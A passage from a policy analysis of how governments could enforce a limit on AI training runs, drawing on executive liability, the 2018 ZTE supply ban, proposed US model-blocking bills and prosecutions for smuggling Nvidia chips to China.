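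Park was fined $250. As Slabe (2026) points out in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, the Supreme Court has largely confined criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. A legislature could probably use the doctrine to convict an AI chief executive of a minor offence when the company exceeded a training limit, but the long prison terms in the Sanders and Casar bill would still require proof of at least recklessness.

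Britain's financial regulators took another approach after the 2008 banking crisis. Since 2016, banks have had to name a senior manager responsible for each important area of their business. Regulators can fine or ban that manager if something goes wrong that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Governments could similarly require a frontier developer to name the executive responsible for declaring all its computing clusters. After a violation, investigators would know whom to question first, and that executive could not claim the declaration was someone else's job.

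Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, doubt that holding named people responsible will work well for autonomous AI. Regulators do this because they assume that those people can foresee and control the risks, but an AI agent may act in ways that nobody foresaw. This is a serious problem for rules about how models behave, but it matters less for a cap on training, since someone has to buy the chips, pay for the electricity and assign both to a project. If AI agents come to plan and launch training runs themselves, however, a manager might truthfully claim not to have known.

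Slabe, a researcher on AI liability, proposes an offence aimed at the company instead. It is modelled on a 2023 British law that makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organisation proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would then be convicted unless it proved that it took reasonable precautions.

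This offence would spare prosecutors from having to prove that a machine or a manager had a guilty mind. A court could also go beyond a fine by withdrawing a model or placing the company under supervision. But the offence would not cover a secret training run that had harmed nobody, and no individual would be convicted under it. To enforce an AI agreement, lawmakers would have to make the offence depend on violating the training limit instead of causing harm, and add a separate penalty for managers.

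### Does personal liability deter?

The evidence is thin. No study cleanly isolates the effect of prosecuting executives from that of fining their companies.

In a 2007 survey for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, companies ranked criminal penalties for individuals as the strongest deterrent to breaking competition law, ahead of fines. American antitrust officials have described cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison there. Both suggest that punishing individuals deters companies, but the survey measured opinions, and the officials have an interest in showing that their policy works.

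Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson tested the question more directly in 1996 by giving business students and executives descriptions of corporate crimes and asking how likely they would be to commit them. People who thought an act was seriously wrong said they were unlikely to commit it whatever the penalty. The threat of punishment made more difference to those with weaker moral objections. That fits the pulp-mill managers, most of whom did not need that threat. It is less reassuring about an AI executive who believes that breaking the agreement is right. What people say about an imaginary crime may also differ from what they do under pressure at work.

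Nevada provides some evidence of how personal liability affects companies' behaviour. The state shields directors and officers from nearly all personal liability to shareholders. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in 2014 that companies incorporated there were 30 to 40 percent more likely than others to publish accounts that they later had to correct. Much of the difference probably arose because careless companies chose Nevada, though Barzuza and Smith found some signs that the law also made companies less careful.

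People caught in corporate fraud are far more likely to lose their jobs than to go to prison. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin traced 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93 percent had lost their jobs and 28 percent had faced criminal charges and penalties. If the manager in the earlier example faced a 93 percent chance of losing a career worth €2 million, as well as a one in ten chance of prison, the threshold would fall from 150 to about 40 percent. These figures cover only people who were caught and named, but they suggest that a ban on working in the industry might deter more than long prison sentences that courts rarely impose.

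The Volkswagen prosecutions did not stop emissions fraud. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, admitted in 2025 that it had submitted false emissions data to American regulators from 2010 to 2019, so its fraud continued for about two years after Schmidt and Liang went to prison. Their sentences may have led other companies to stop cheating or never start, but nobody can count how many.

### Blaming juniors and silencing staff

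Critics of personal liability object that it tends to fall on the wrong people. In Braunschweig the defendants accused one another and Winterkorn, and saw themselves as scapegoats for a failure of management, according to heise online's *Emissions fraud*. The objection has some force, since both people imprisoned in the United States worked well below board level and the two chief executives have so far avoided prison. But defendants have an obvious interest in blaming their superiors, and the four convicted in Braunschweig were not junior.

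Senior-manager rules partly address the objection because they require the company to name the responsible executive before anything goes wrong. Prosecutors can also offer engineers leniency for evidence against their superiors, but the offer must be worth accepting. Liang cooperated with American investigators, and the judge still gave him a longer sentence than prosecutors had requested.

Fear of prosecution may also discourage staff from reporting problems, because an engineer who has worked on an illegal project confesses to a crime by reporting it. Shortly before Volkswagen admitted the fraud, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, according to the facts the company accepted in its American guilty plea. Later in 2015, the company promised not to dismiss or sue employees who came forward by a deadline, but it could not promise them immunity from prosecution.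 About 50 employees came forward.

Managers can also punish people who report problems. In 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. They could fine him personally because the senior-manager rules applied to him. Personal liability can therefore protect reporting as well as discourage it.

A law enforcing an AI agreement could give immunity to any employee who reported a forbidden run while it was still under way, and reserve prison for those who ordered or concealed it. In a project with hundreds of staff, making each person even slightly more willing to report makes exposure much more likely, so immunity could deter violations more than adding a few years to a manager's sentence.

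## The ZTE ban: cutting a company off from suppliers and markets

A government can threaten a company's survival without a trial by forbidding other firms to supply it. In April 2018 the United States did this to ZTE, then China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment. ZTE stopped its main operations within four weeks. Two months later it resumed business, because President Trump had intervened after China's leader, Xi Jinping, raised the matter with him.

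### Shipments to Iran and North Korea

American export controls still apply to certain American parts and software after they leave the United States. A Chinese company that builds them into its own equipment needs a licence to send that equipment to a country under American embargo. Between 2010 and 2016, ZTE sent Iran about $32 million of American goods without licences, as part of contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It also made 283 shipments to North Korea.

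Reuters reported on the Iranian sales in 2012, and American investigators opened a case. ZTE paused the shipments, then resumed them through another company in 2013, during the investigation. It hid the new sales from its own lawyers. A team of at least 13 employees removed the evidence from the company's records, and each signed an agreement to pay ZTE about $150,000 if they talked.

ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2018). It had to pay $892 million, and the other $300 million would fall due only if it broke the settlement. As Orrick explains in *ZTE Trade Controls Denial Order* (2018), ZTE also accepted an independent monitor and a suspended denial order. The order would ban American exports to the company, and the department could activate it at any time in the next seven years if ZTE offended again.

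Suppose ZTE earned $200 million from the illegal sales and kept it even after being caught. If it had expected to pay a penalty of $892 million, a 22 percent chance of being caught would have been enough to deter it. But the penalty was a record for an export-control case, so ZTE had no reason to expect one that large.

### Two false letters

In November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE wrote to the Commerce Department about its discipline of 39 employees involved in the violations. It had dismissed four senior people, but contrary to its letters, the other 35 had received their full bonuses and no reprimands. According to the legal news site JD Supra, this was revealed only after the department asked for documents proving the discipline. ZTE admitted the false statements on 6 March 2018.

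The department activated the ban on 15 April through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018). The ban was to last until 13 March 2025, according to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018). ZTE (2018) protested that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 alone and had handed over 132,000 pages of documents.

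The second letter is hard to reconcile with deterrence theory. ZTE lied in it four months after the settlement, when the suspended ban was already in force. The company was worth roughly $20 billion. If cutting the bonuses and issuing the reprimands would have cost it $10 million in money and goodwill, the deterrence threshold was about 0.05 percent, and the department could check the claim by asking for the paperwork. Perhaps ZTE's managers didn't believe the department would ever activate the ban, or perhaps whoever prepared the letter wasn't thinking about the company's survival.

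### Eighty-nine days

The ban worked through ZTE's suppliers, who faced penalties if they sold it anything subject to American export controls. American companies provided an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips and Corning's glass, according to JD Supra. ZTE could not replace these parts quickly. On 9 May the company, which had about 75,000 employees, announced that its main operations had stopped.

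Four days later, Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, and that China had lost too many jobs. He later said Xi had asked him to look into the case. He also mentioned ZTE's American suppliers and the trade deal he was negotiating with China, so Xi's request may not have been his only reason for helping ZTE.

The Commerce Department announced a new settlement on 7 June and lifted the ban on 13 July. The ban had been due to last nearly seven years but was in force for 89 days. The Senate had passed a defence bill that would have restored it, but Congress dropped the provision from the final version.

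| | March 2017 settlement | June 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $892 million | $1 billion |
| Further sum at risk | $300 million, suspended | $400 million, in escrow |
| Suspended ban | 7 years | 10 years |
| Control over the company | Independent monitor | New board and senior managers within 30 days, and compliance staff chosen by the department |

The ban forced ZTE to make much larger concessions than the first fine had. The company replaced its whole board in a month and let a foreign government choose its overseers. But ZTE survived, losing about $1 billion in 2018 and returning to profit in 2019.

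### What a ban is worth if governments may lift it

A company that had watched the ZTE case would not assume that a ban was certain to destroy it. If a $20 billion company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that politicians will lift the ban in return for a $2 billion settlement, its expected loss from the ban is $3.8 billion, less than a fifth of the $20 billion it would lose if the ban stayed in place.

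The next table applies this to the $500 billion developer from the earlier examples, which forfeits its gain if caught. It assumes a settlement would cost the developer $10 billion. The last column adds the 1 percent chance of a $5 trillion lead, which raises the developer's expected gain to about $55 billion.

| What the developer expects | Expected loss | Threshold for a $5 billion gain | Threshold for a $55 billion gain |
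|---|---|---|---|
| The ban is permanent | $500 billion | 1% | 10% |
| 90% chance of a settlement | $59 billion | 8% | 48% |
| Certain settlement | $10 billion | 33% | 85% |

A ban that the government probably won't keep in place still strongly deters cheating for ordinary profit, but it is a much weaker deterrent to a developer that hopes for a decisive advantage.

The United States restricted sales to Huawei, a larger Chinese telecoms company than ZTE, in 2019 and kept the restrictions despite Beijing's objections. Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, but the company survived, and by 2023 it was selling a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Cutting off supplies therefore threatens a company most when it has no other supplier, and each cutoff gives other companies in that position a reason to find one. AI developers depend mainly on chips, and export controls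 on chips have their own enforcement problems.

### American proposals to block AI models

A government can forbid its own developers to release or run a model, so it doesn't need an export ban against them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before the US Congress that would create this power. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, but none has become law.

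Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block models, but it is the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

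The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how blocking would work under the July version of FRONTIER. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary determination that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

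| Proposal or law | Who can stop a model | On what showing |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | None needed: no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Model is unacceptably dangerous |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Catastrophic risk, which the court judges for itself |
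| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the rules or serious systemic risk |

Under licensing, the developer must wait until the regulator is satisfied, whereas under the other American proposals the model stays in use until the government makes its case. But MONITOR's licence applies to release, and a developer seeking a decisive advantage might never release its model, instead using it internally to do research or design a better one. The SAFE draft and the July version of FRONTIER are better suited to an AI agreement in this respect because both cover internal use. The SAFE draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, limit how fast a company's models improve or what goes into developing them.

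None of these powers targets a training run that is illegal only because of its size. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, 100 times the limit in the MIRI draft, and let the regulator raise that figure but not lower it. To stop a run that broke an agreement, the Secretary would also have had to show that the model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A law implementing an agreement should make exceeding the limit enough to justify an order.

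The powers would also take time to start. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would begin only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay far too long at the current pace of AI progress. The July version of FRONTIER gave the regulator 180 days to write its main rules and large developers at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

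Even then, a power to block depends on the regulator's staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns of another plan for pre-release tests that such a requirement binds only as far as CAISI can keep up with new models. It also suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private assessors. That favours the SAFE draft over the other two bills, which rely on private verifiers.

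### Current practice in America and Europe

The American government already reviews models before release, though no statute requires it. A June 2026 executive order created voluntary reviews of advanced models' cyber risks, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). In practice, the administration seems to expect developers to wait for approval, since Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's licensing as a formal version of what the administration does now. The White House has also given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

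An informal system can move quickly, but it is weaker as a deterrent because developers cannot look up what would get a model blocked or for how long. A foreign government that wants to know whether Washington would enforce an agreement against American companies cannot look this up either.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, and can fine those that refuse. It can do this even to an American developer whose own government is shielding it. If Europe accounted for a fifth of the $500 billion developer's value, losing that market would cost the developer $100 billion, so a roughly 5 percent chance of losing it would be enough to offset a $5 billion gain.

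However, the Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, so a secret training run would not in itself be a breach. The Commission would need grounds to act against the models the developer sells in Europe. The US government could also press the Commission to relent, as the Chinese government pressed the US over ZTE.

### Companies too important to shut down

The most serious objection to all these powers is that a government will not use them against a company it depends on. The ZTE ban also hurt American suppliers, and Trump cited those suppliers when he reversed the ban. A ban on a large AI developer would hurt its customers too, including hospitals, banks and government departments that had built its models into their work.

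Banking offers a precedent. In 2012 the British bank HSBC admitted that it had failed to stop drug cartels from laundering money and had broken American sanctions. It paid about $1.9 billion and avoided prosecution. Republican staff of a House committee reported in 2016 that Justice Department leaders had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute because they feared the effect on the financial system, and that British officials had warned them of the same danger.

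Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would make such concerns part of the legal test for blocking an AI model. Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

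Under this test, a developer becomes harder to stop as more people rely on it, because the loss of service is immediate and easy to prove, while the catastrophe may never happen. The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

One reason to involve a court is that a power to close AI companies could be abused. Hashim thinks Anthropic wanted protection from an executive branch that had already targeted it arbitrarily. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan 2026) describes another way to provide that protection. Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would let the government block a release first and let the company challenge the decision in court afterward. An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety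 bill*. Anthropic later said it would revise the part that overrides state laws.

The objection is weaker against a secret training run, because a secret model has no customers. A government could delete the model and halt new training while leaving the developer's older models in service. This would take away the developer's gain without interrupting customers' work, but the government would still need a penalty it was willing to impose.

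One such penalty would fall on the owners and managers. Since 2010, American regulators have been able to take over a large failing financial company and keep its essential services running, while shareholders lose their money and the responsible managers lose their jobs. ZTE's second settlement did part of this by removing the managers and keeping the business. However, a government that took over an AI developer and kept the forbidden model would itself be violating the agreement.

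### Starting with smaller penalties

Governments could also impose penalties in steps, reserving a shutdown for companies that defy earlier penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would give them the technical means to do this. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A regulator could then order a developer to slow a model down before ordering it to switch the model off. But a developer that had hidden a cluster from the government would be unlikely to install a switch there.

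Smaller penalties harm the public less, so a developer has more reason to believe the government will impose them. If the $500 billion developer sells $50 billion of services a year, a 90-day suspension of sales would cost it about $12 billion in revenue. In the table, the developer loses its $5 billion gain only if the government responds, and the chances of a response are assumptions.

| Response to a violation | Loss | Chance the government carries it out | Deterrence threshold |
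|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day suspension | $12 billion | 80% | 37% |
| Permanent shutdown | $500 billion | 1% | 99% |
| Permanent shutdown | $500 billion | 5% | 20% |
| Suspension, or shutdown in the worst cases | $12 billion or $500 billion | 80% or 5% | 13% |

The suspension deters better than the shutdown only if the developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is below about 3 percent. Above that, the shutdown deters more, even though the government would almost never use it. Smaller penalties should therefore supplement the threat of a shutdown rather than replace it.

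The penalty for defying each step also has to outweigh the loss from obeying it. Under the July version of FRONTIER, a developer that ignored an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 90 days could bring a fine of up to $900 million, far less than the $12 billion in sales the developer might lose by obeying. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, which would probably matter more than the fine to a company of this size.

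Going through enforcement steps also takes time, and each warning or hearing would give a developer close to a decisive advantage longer to reach it. A regulator could avoid this by halting the training run on the first day and working through the penalties afterwards. The July version of FRONTIER allowed something similar, since the Secretary could skip advance notice when the danger was too imminent to give it.

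The 2017 ZTE settlement already allowed for graduated penalties. The Commerce Department could have collected the suspended $300 million when it discovered the false letters. Instead, it went straight to a ban that threatened to destroy the company because ZTE had not issued reprimands or cut bonuses as promised. The department had to retreat within weeks. Collecting the $300 million would have been much easier to defend to Beijing and to American suppliers, and the department could still have imposed the ban later.

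## Smuggled Nvidia chips: making vendors and cloud providers responsible

The ZTE ban took effect quickly because ZTE's American suppliers obeyed it. A frontier developer also depends on suppliers, because it must buy thousands of specialised chips, mostly from the American company Nvidia, or rent them from a cloud provider. A government enforcing an AI agreement could therefore punish a violator's suppliers as well as the violator. American controls on AI chips are the best available test of this idea. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them there.

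### When a supplier can stop a violation

Lawyers call a third party a gatekeeper if a wrongdoer needs its goods or services and it can refuse to provide them. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) set four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable for someone else's misconduct. Penalties on the wrongdoers must be too weak to deter them. The gatekeeper must not already have enough reason of its own to refuse. Its refusal must stop the misconduct, which it won't if the wrongdoer can go to another supplier. And the law must be able to make the gatekeeper detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

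Chip smuggling meets the first two conditions. Smugglers often work through companies with nothing to lose. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that an American prosecutor described Hao Global, a Texas company in one of the cases below, as a shell with virtually no assets. A large fine means little to such a company. A vendor does have assets to lose, but it earns money on every sale. The third condition holds as long as few companies make competitive chips. It will weaken as Chinese chipmakers improve, because Beijing would decide which buyers they could refuse. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, since a smuggler's order can look just like a lawful one.

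A gatekeeper's basic duty is to refuse, but the law can also require it to check customers and report suspicious ones. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how regulators already make large firms reserve a right to inspect their business partners and punish those that break the rules. This helps agencies with few staff, but Van Loo warns that badly designed duties would give private companies power without accountability. Checks also cost money, and a nervous vendor may turn away honest customers.

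Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers that act as bouncers, deciding once whether to let someone in, from those that act as chaperones and stay with the client. A chip vendor is mostly a bouncer, because it loses control of a chip after selling it. A cloud provider is a chaperone and can cut off a customer during a training run.

### Charges and convictions

By November 2026, American prosecutors under President Trump had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). The table covers five cases, and most of the amounts in it are allegations.

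| Case | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought by an intermediary, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer | More than $300 million of servers | Owner charged, October 2026 |
| Orders in the names of Thai companies | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million | Three people charged |
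| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Owner and company pleaded guilty, October 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 older A100 chips | Four people arrested, November 2025 |

The largest case involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that they had a company in Southeast Asia buy $2.5 billion worth of servers and pass many of them on to China. The department doesn't give a total for the servers that reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth went there during a few weeks in spring 2025. FDD (2026), a brief from the Foundation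 for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the case a major success for federal law enforcement.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea deal requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and Liaw is due in court in May 2027 (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026).

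The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges that Earthmade's owner, Greg Lui, used false paperwork and shipments through third countries. No court has ruled on those charges. The strongest finding is against Hao Global, because its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, admitted the offence. The Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* dates his exports and attempted exports to between October 2024 and May 2025.

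The Super Micro case shows how a vendor's own insiders can defeat its checks. If the allegations are true, the company's compliance staff did inspect the customer, but a board member and his partners had arranged for them to see non-working replicas. Fining the company might push it to improve its inspections, but would do less to deter an executive who profits from evading them.

News of other arrests also seems to have had little effect. According to the indictment, Fortune (2026) reports, associates sent Liaw news of smuggling cases in March and August 2025, and he carried on. Most of the firms in Thornton and colleagues' survey responded to news of a penalty by checking for mistakes, but such a check would not stop someone who is already breaking the law on purpose.

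### Megaspeed and what Nvidia knew

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case because nobody has charged it or Nvidia with anything. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia's inspectors found servers holding the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may or may not have gone to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, cites Bloomberg's reporting on the gap.

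The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Commerce officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Two accounts differ on what happened to Commerce's own inquiry, though both could be true. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times report that the inquiry stopped after Nvidia's lawyer intervened. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the pause to the Justice Department.

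Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed Nvidia had complied with export controls and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. He accepted that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said he believed Megaspeed had not done so. He said Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after getting the impression during inspections that Megaspeed did not want some boxes examined. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) also reports questions about Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang said he had given her no confidential information.

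Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or Huang, and called the company a cooperative partner. On the same programme, the chair of the House committee on China called Huang's testimony "not credible" (Stanciuc, *Blanche says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*, 2026). Blanche's view deserves weight because his department has seen documents that the public has not. But it is based on investigations of Nvidia's customers that did not target Nvidia, and it may change as those investigations continue (Reuters, *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement*, 2026).

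### How much smuggling the authorities find

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there. Its 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combined two calculations. One added up the known allegations and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. The other estimated the resale market inside China from the number of dealers and how much each sold.

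We can't use the first calculation to estimate how often smugglers get caught, because it depends on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed a rate of 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resale calculation is more useful here, and gives a median of 700,000 chips and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The table compares those totals with the number of chips in three American prosecutions (Super Micro, Hao Global and Janford) and in all public allegations.

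| What counts as detected | H100 equivalents | Share of 230,000 | Share of 700,000 | Share of 2.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that prosecutors specifically say left for China | 31,000 | 13% | 4% | 1% |
| All chips in the three prosecutions | 143,000 | 62% | 20% | 6% |
| All public allegations, including journalists' reports | 282,000 | over 100% | 40% | 12% |

The first row assumes that the $510 million of Super Micro servers held the same computing power per dollar as the rest. On the middle estimate, prosecutors have dealt with between 4 and 20 percent of the smuggled computing power. The Super Micro case accounts for nearly all of that share, so the share is not quite the chance that a given smuggler will get caught. Without that case, it falls to about 0.3 percent.

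Other evidence points to a large hidden trade. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Differences in record-keeping may explain part of the gap. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found diverted chips in just six months of public records and thinks the true volume is almost certainly higher than what it found.

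Detection has also been slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before the arrests, so the authorities would have missed a 12-month response window if an AI agreement had set one. Small shipments matter too. Hao Global's plea deal indicates that 1,776 of its chips reached China. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 16 days.

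### The agency that enforces the controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the controls. In fiscal 2026, its enforcement unit had $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials overseas to cover every controlled technology and every country. At one point a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle and should be "orders of magnitude larger". The administration has asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas.

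Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress more agents would pay for themselves in fines. They may, but fine revenue is a poor measure of success, since an agency that deterred every smuggler would collect no fines.

The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the illegal transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters (2026), who runs the enforcement unit, told Congress that this is too low to deter. If a smuggler buys $100 million of chips and resells them in China for double, the top of Epoch AI's range, the gain is $100 million and the maximum fine is $200 million. The deterrence threshold is then 50 percent if the smuggler keeps the profit and 33 percent if the government confiscates it, both well above 20 percent. Prison terms of up to 20 years lower the threshold for anyone the police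 can reach, but not for a company with no assets or a broker who stays in China, where selling these chips is legal.

Vendors are easier to punish. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a blacklisted company. That was the legal maximum, twice the value of the sales (about $126 million). Exyte, an engineering firm, paid $1.5 million for an offence closer to a gatekeeper's, failing to prevent transfers to blacklisted companies within a country.

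### Knowledge, wilful blindness or negligence

A vendor that ships restricted chips to China without a licence can owe a civil fine regardless of what it believed. If it sells lawfully to a buyer in Malaysia who then sends the chips on to China, the vendor's liability generally depends on what it knew. Under American export rules, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the chips will be sent on, and the government can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. Under official guidance, exporters should look into warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the customer's business. If there are none, they may normally rely on what the customer tells them.

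Lawmakers dispute whether this is enough. Nvidia's defence is that it did not know. The Commerce Department can remove doubt about what a company knew by sending it an "is informed" letter, which says that it needs a licence to sell to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed and stopped selling voluntarily. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025. According to House Republicans, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not recall or did not know what checks the company had made on Megaspeed. A chief executive might well not know this about one customer, but a rule that punishes only knowing violations gives executives a reason not to investigate their customers.

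The standard of proof strongly affects deterrence. In the next table, a vendor would make a $30 million profit on a $100 million order from a smuggler. If caught, it keeps that profit but faces the maximum fine of $200 million. The chances of proof are assumptions.

| Standard | What the government must prove about the vendor | Chance of proving it | Deterrence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | It knew the chips would go to China | 20% | 75% |
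| Wilful blindness | It strongly suspected this and avoided finding out | 50% | 30% |
| Negligence | A careful vendor would have found out | 80% | 19% |
| Strict liability | Nothing beyond the sale | 100% | 15% |

If the authorities discover about 20 percent of smuggling, only the last two standards deter this vendor.

Tougher rules can also hurt lawful trade. A vendor rarely knows that a customer is a smuggler, so it has to act on suspicion. Under strict liability, with a 20 percent chance of discovery, selling to an actual smuggler brings an expected fine of $40 million. The vendor would refuse a sale with a $30 million profit only if it thought the customer was at least 75 percent likely to be a smuggler. A fine ten times as large would lower that threshold to 7.5 percent, and the vendor would then turn away about 12 honest customers for every smuggler. Some of those honest customers would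 buy from foreign competitors instead.

Negligence is a better rule if the law states clearly which checks are enough. A vendor could spend $1 million inspecting the buyer's data centre, make the sale if nothing looked wrong, and owe nothing if the buyer had deceived it. If the law left the standard vague, vendors would refuse doubtful customers much as they would under strict liability. Huang told senators that chips are hard to track through a chain of server makers, data centres and cloud companies. That is a good reason to limit the duty to direct customers and very large resales, but not to remove it.

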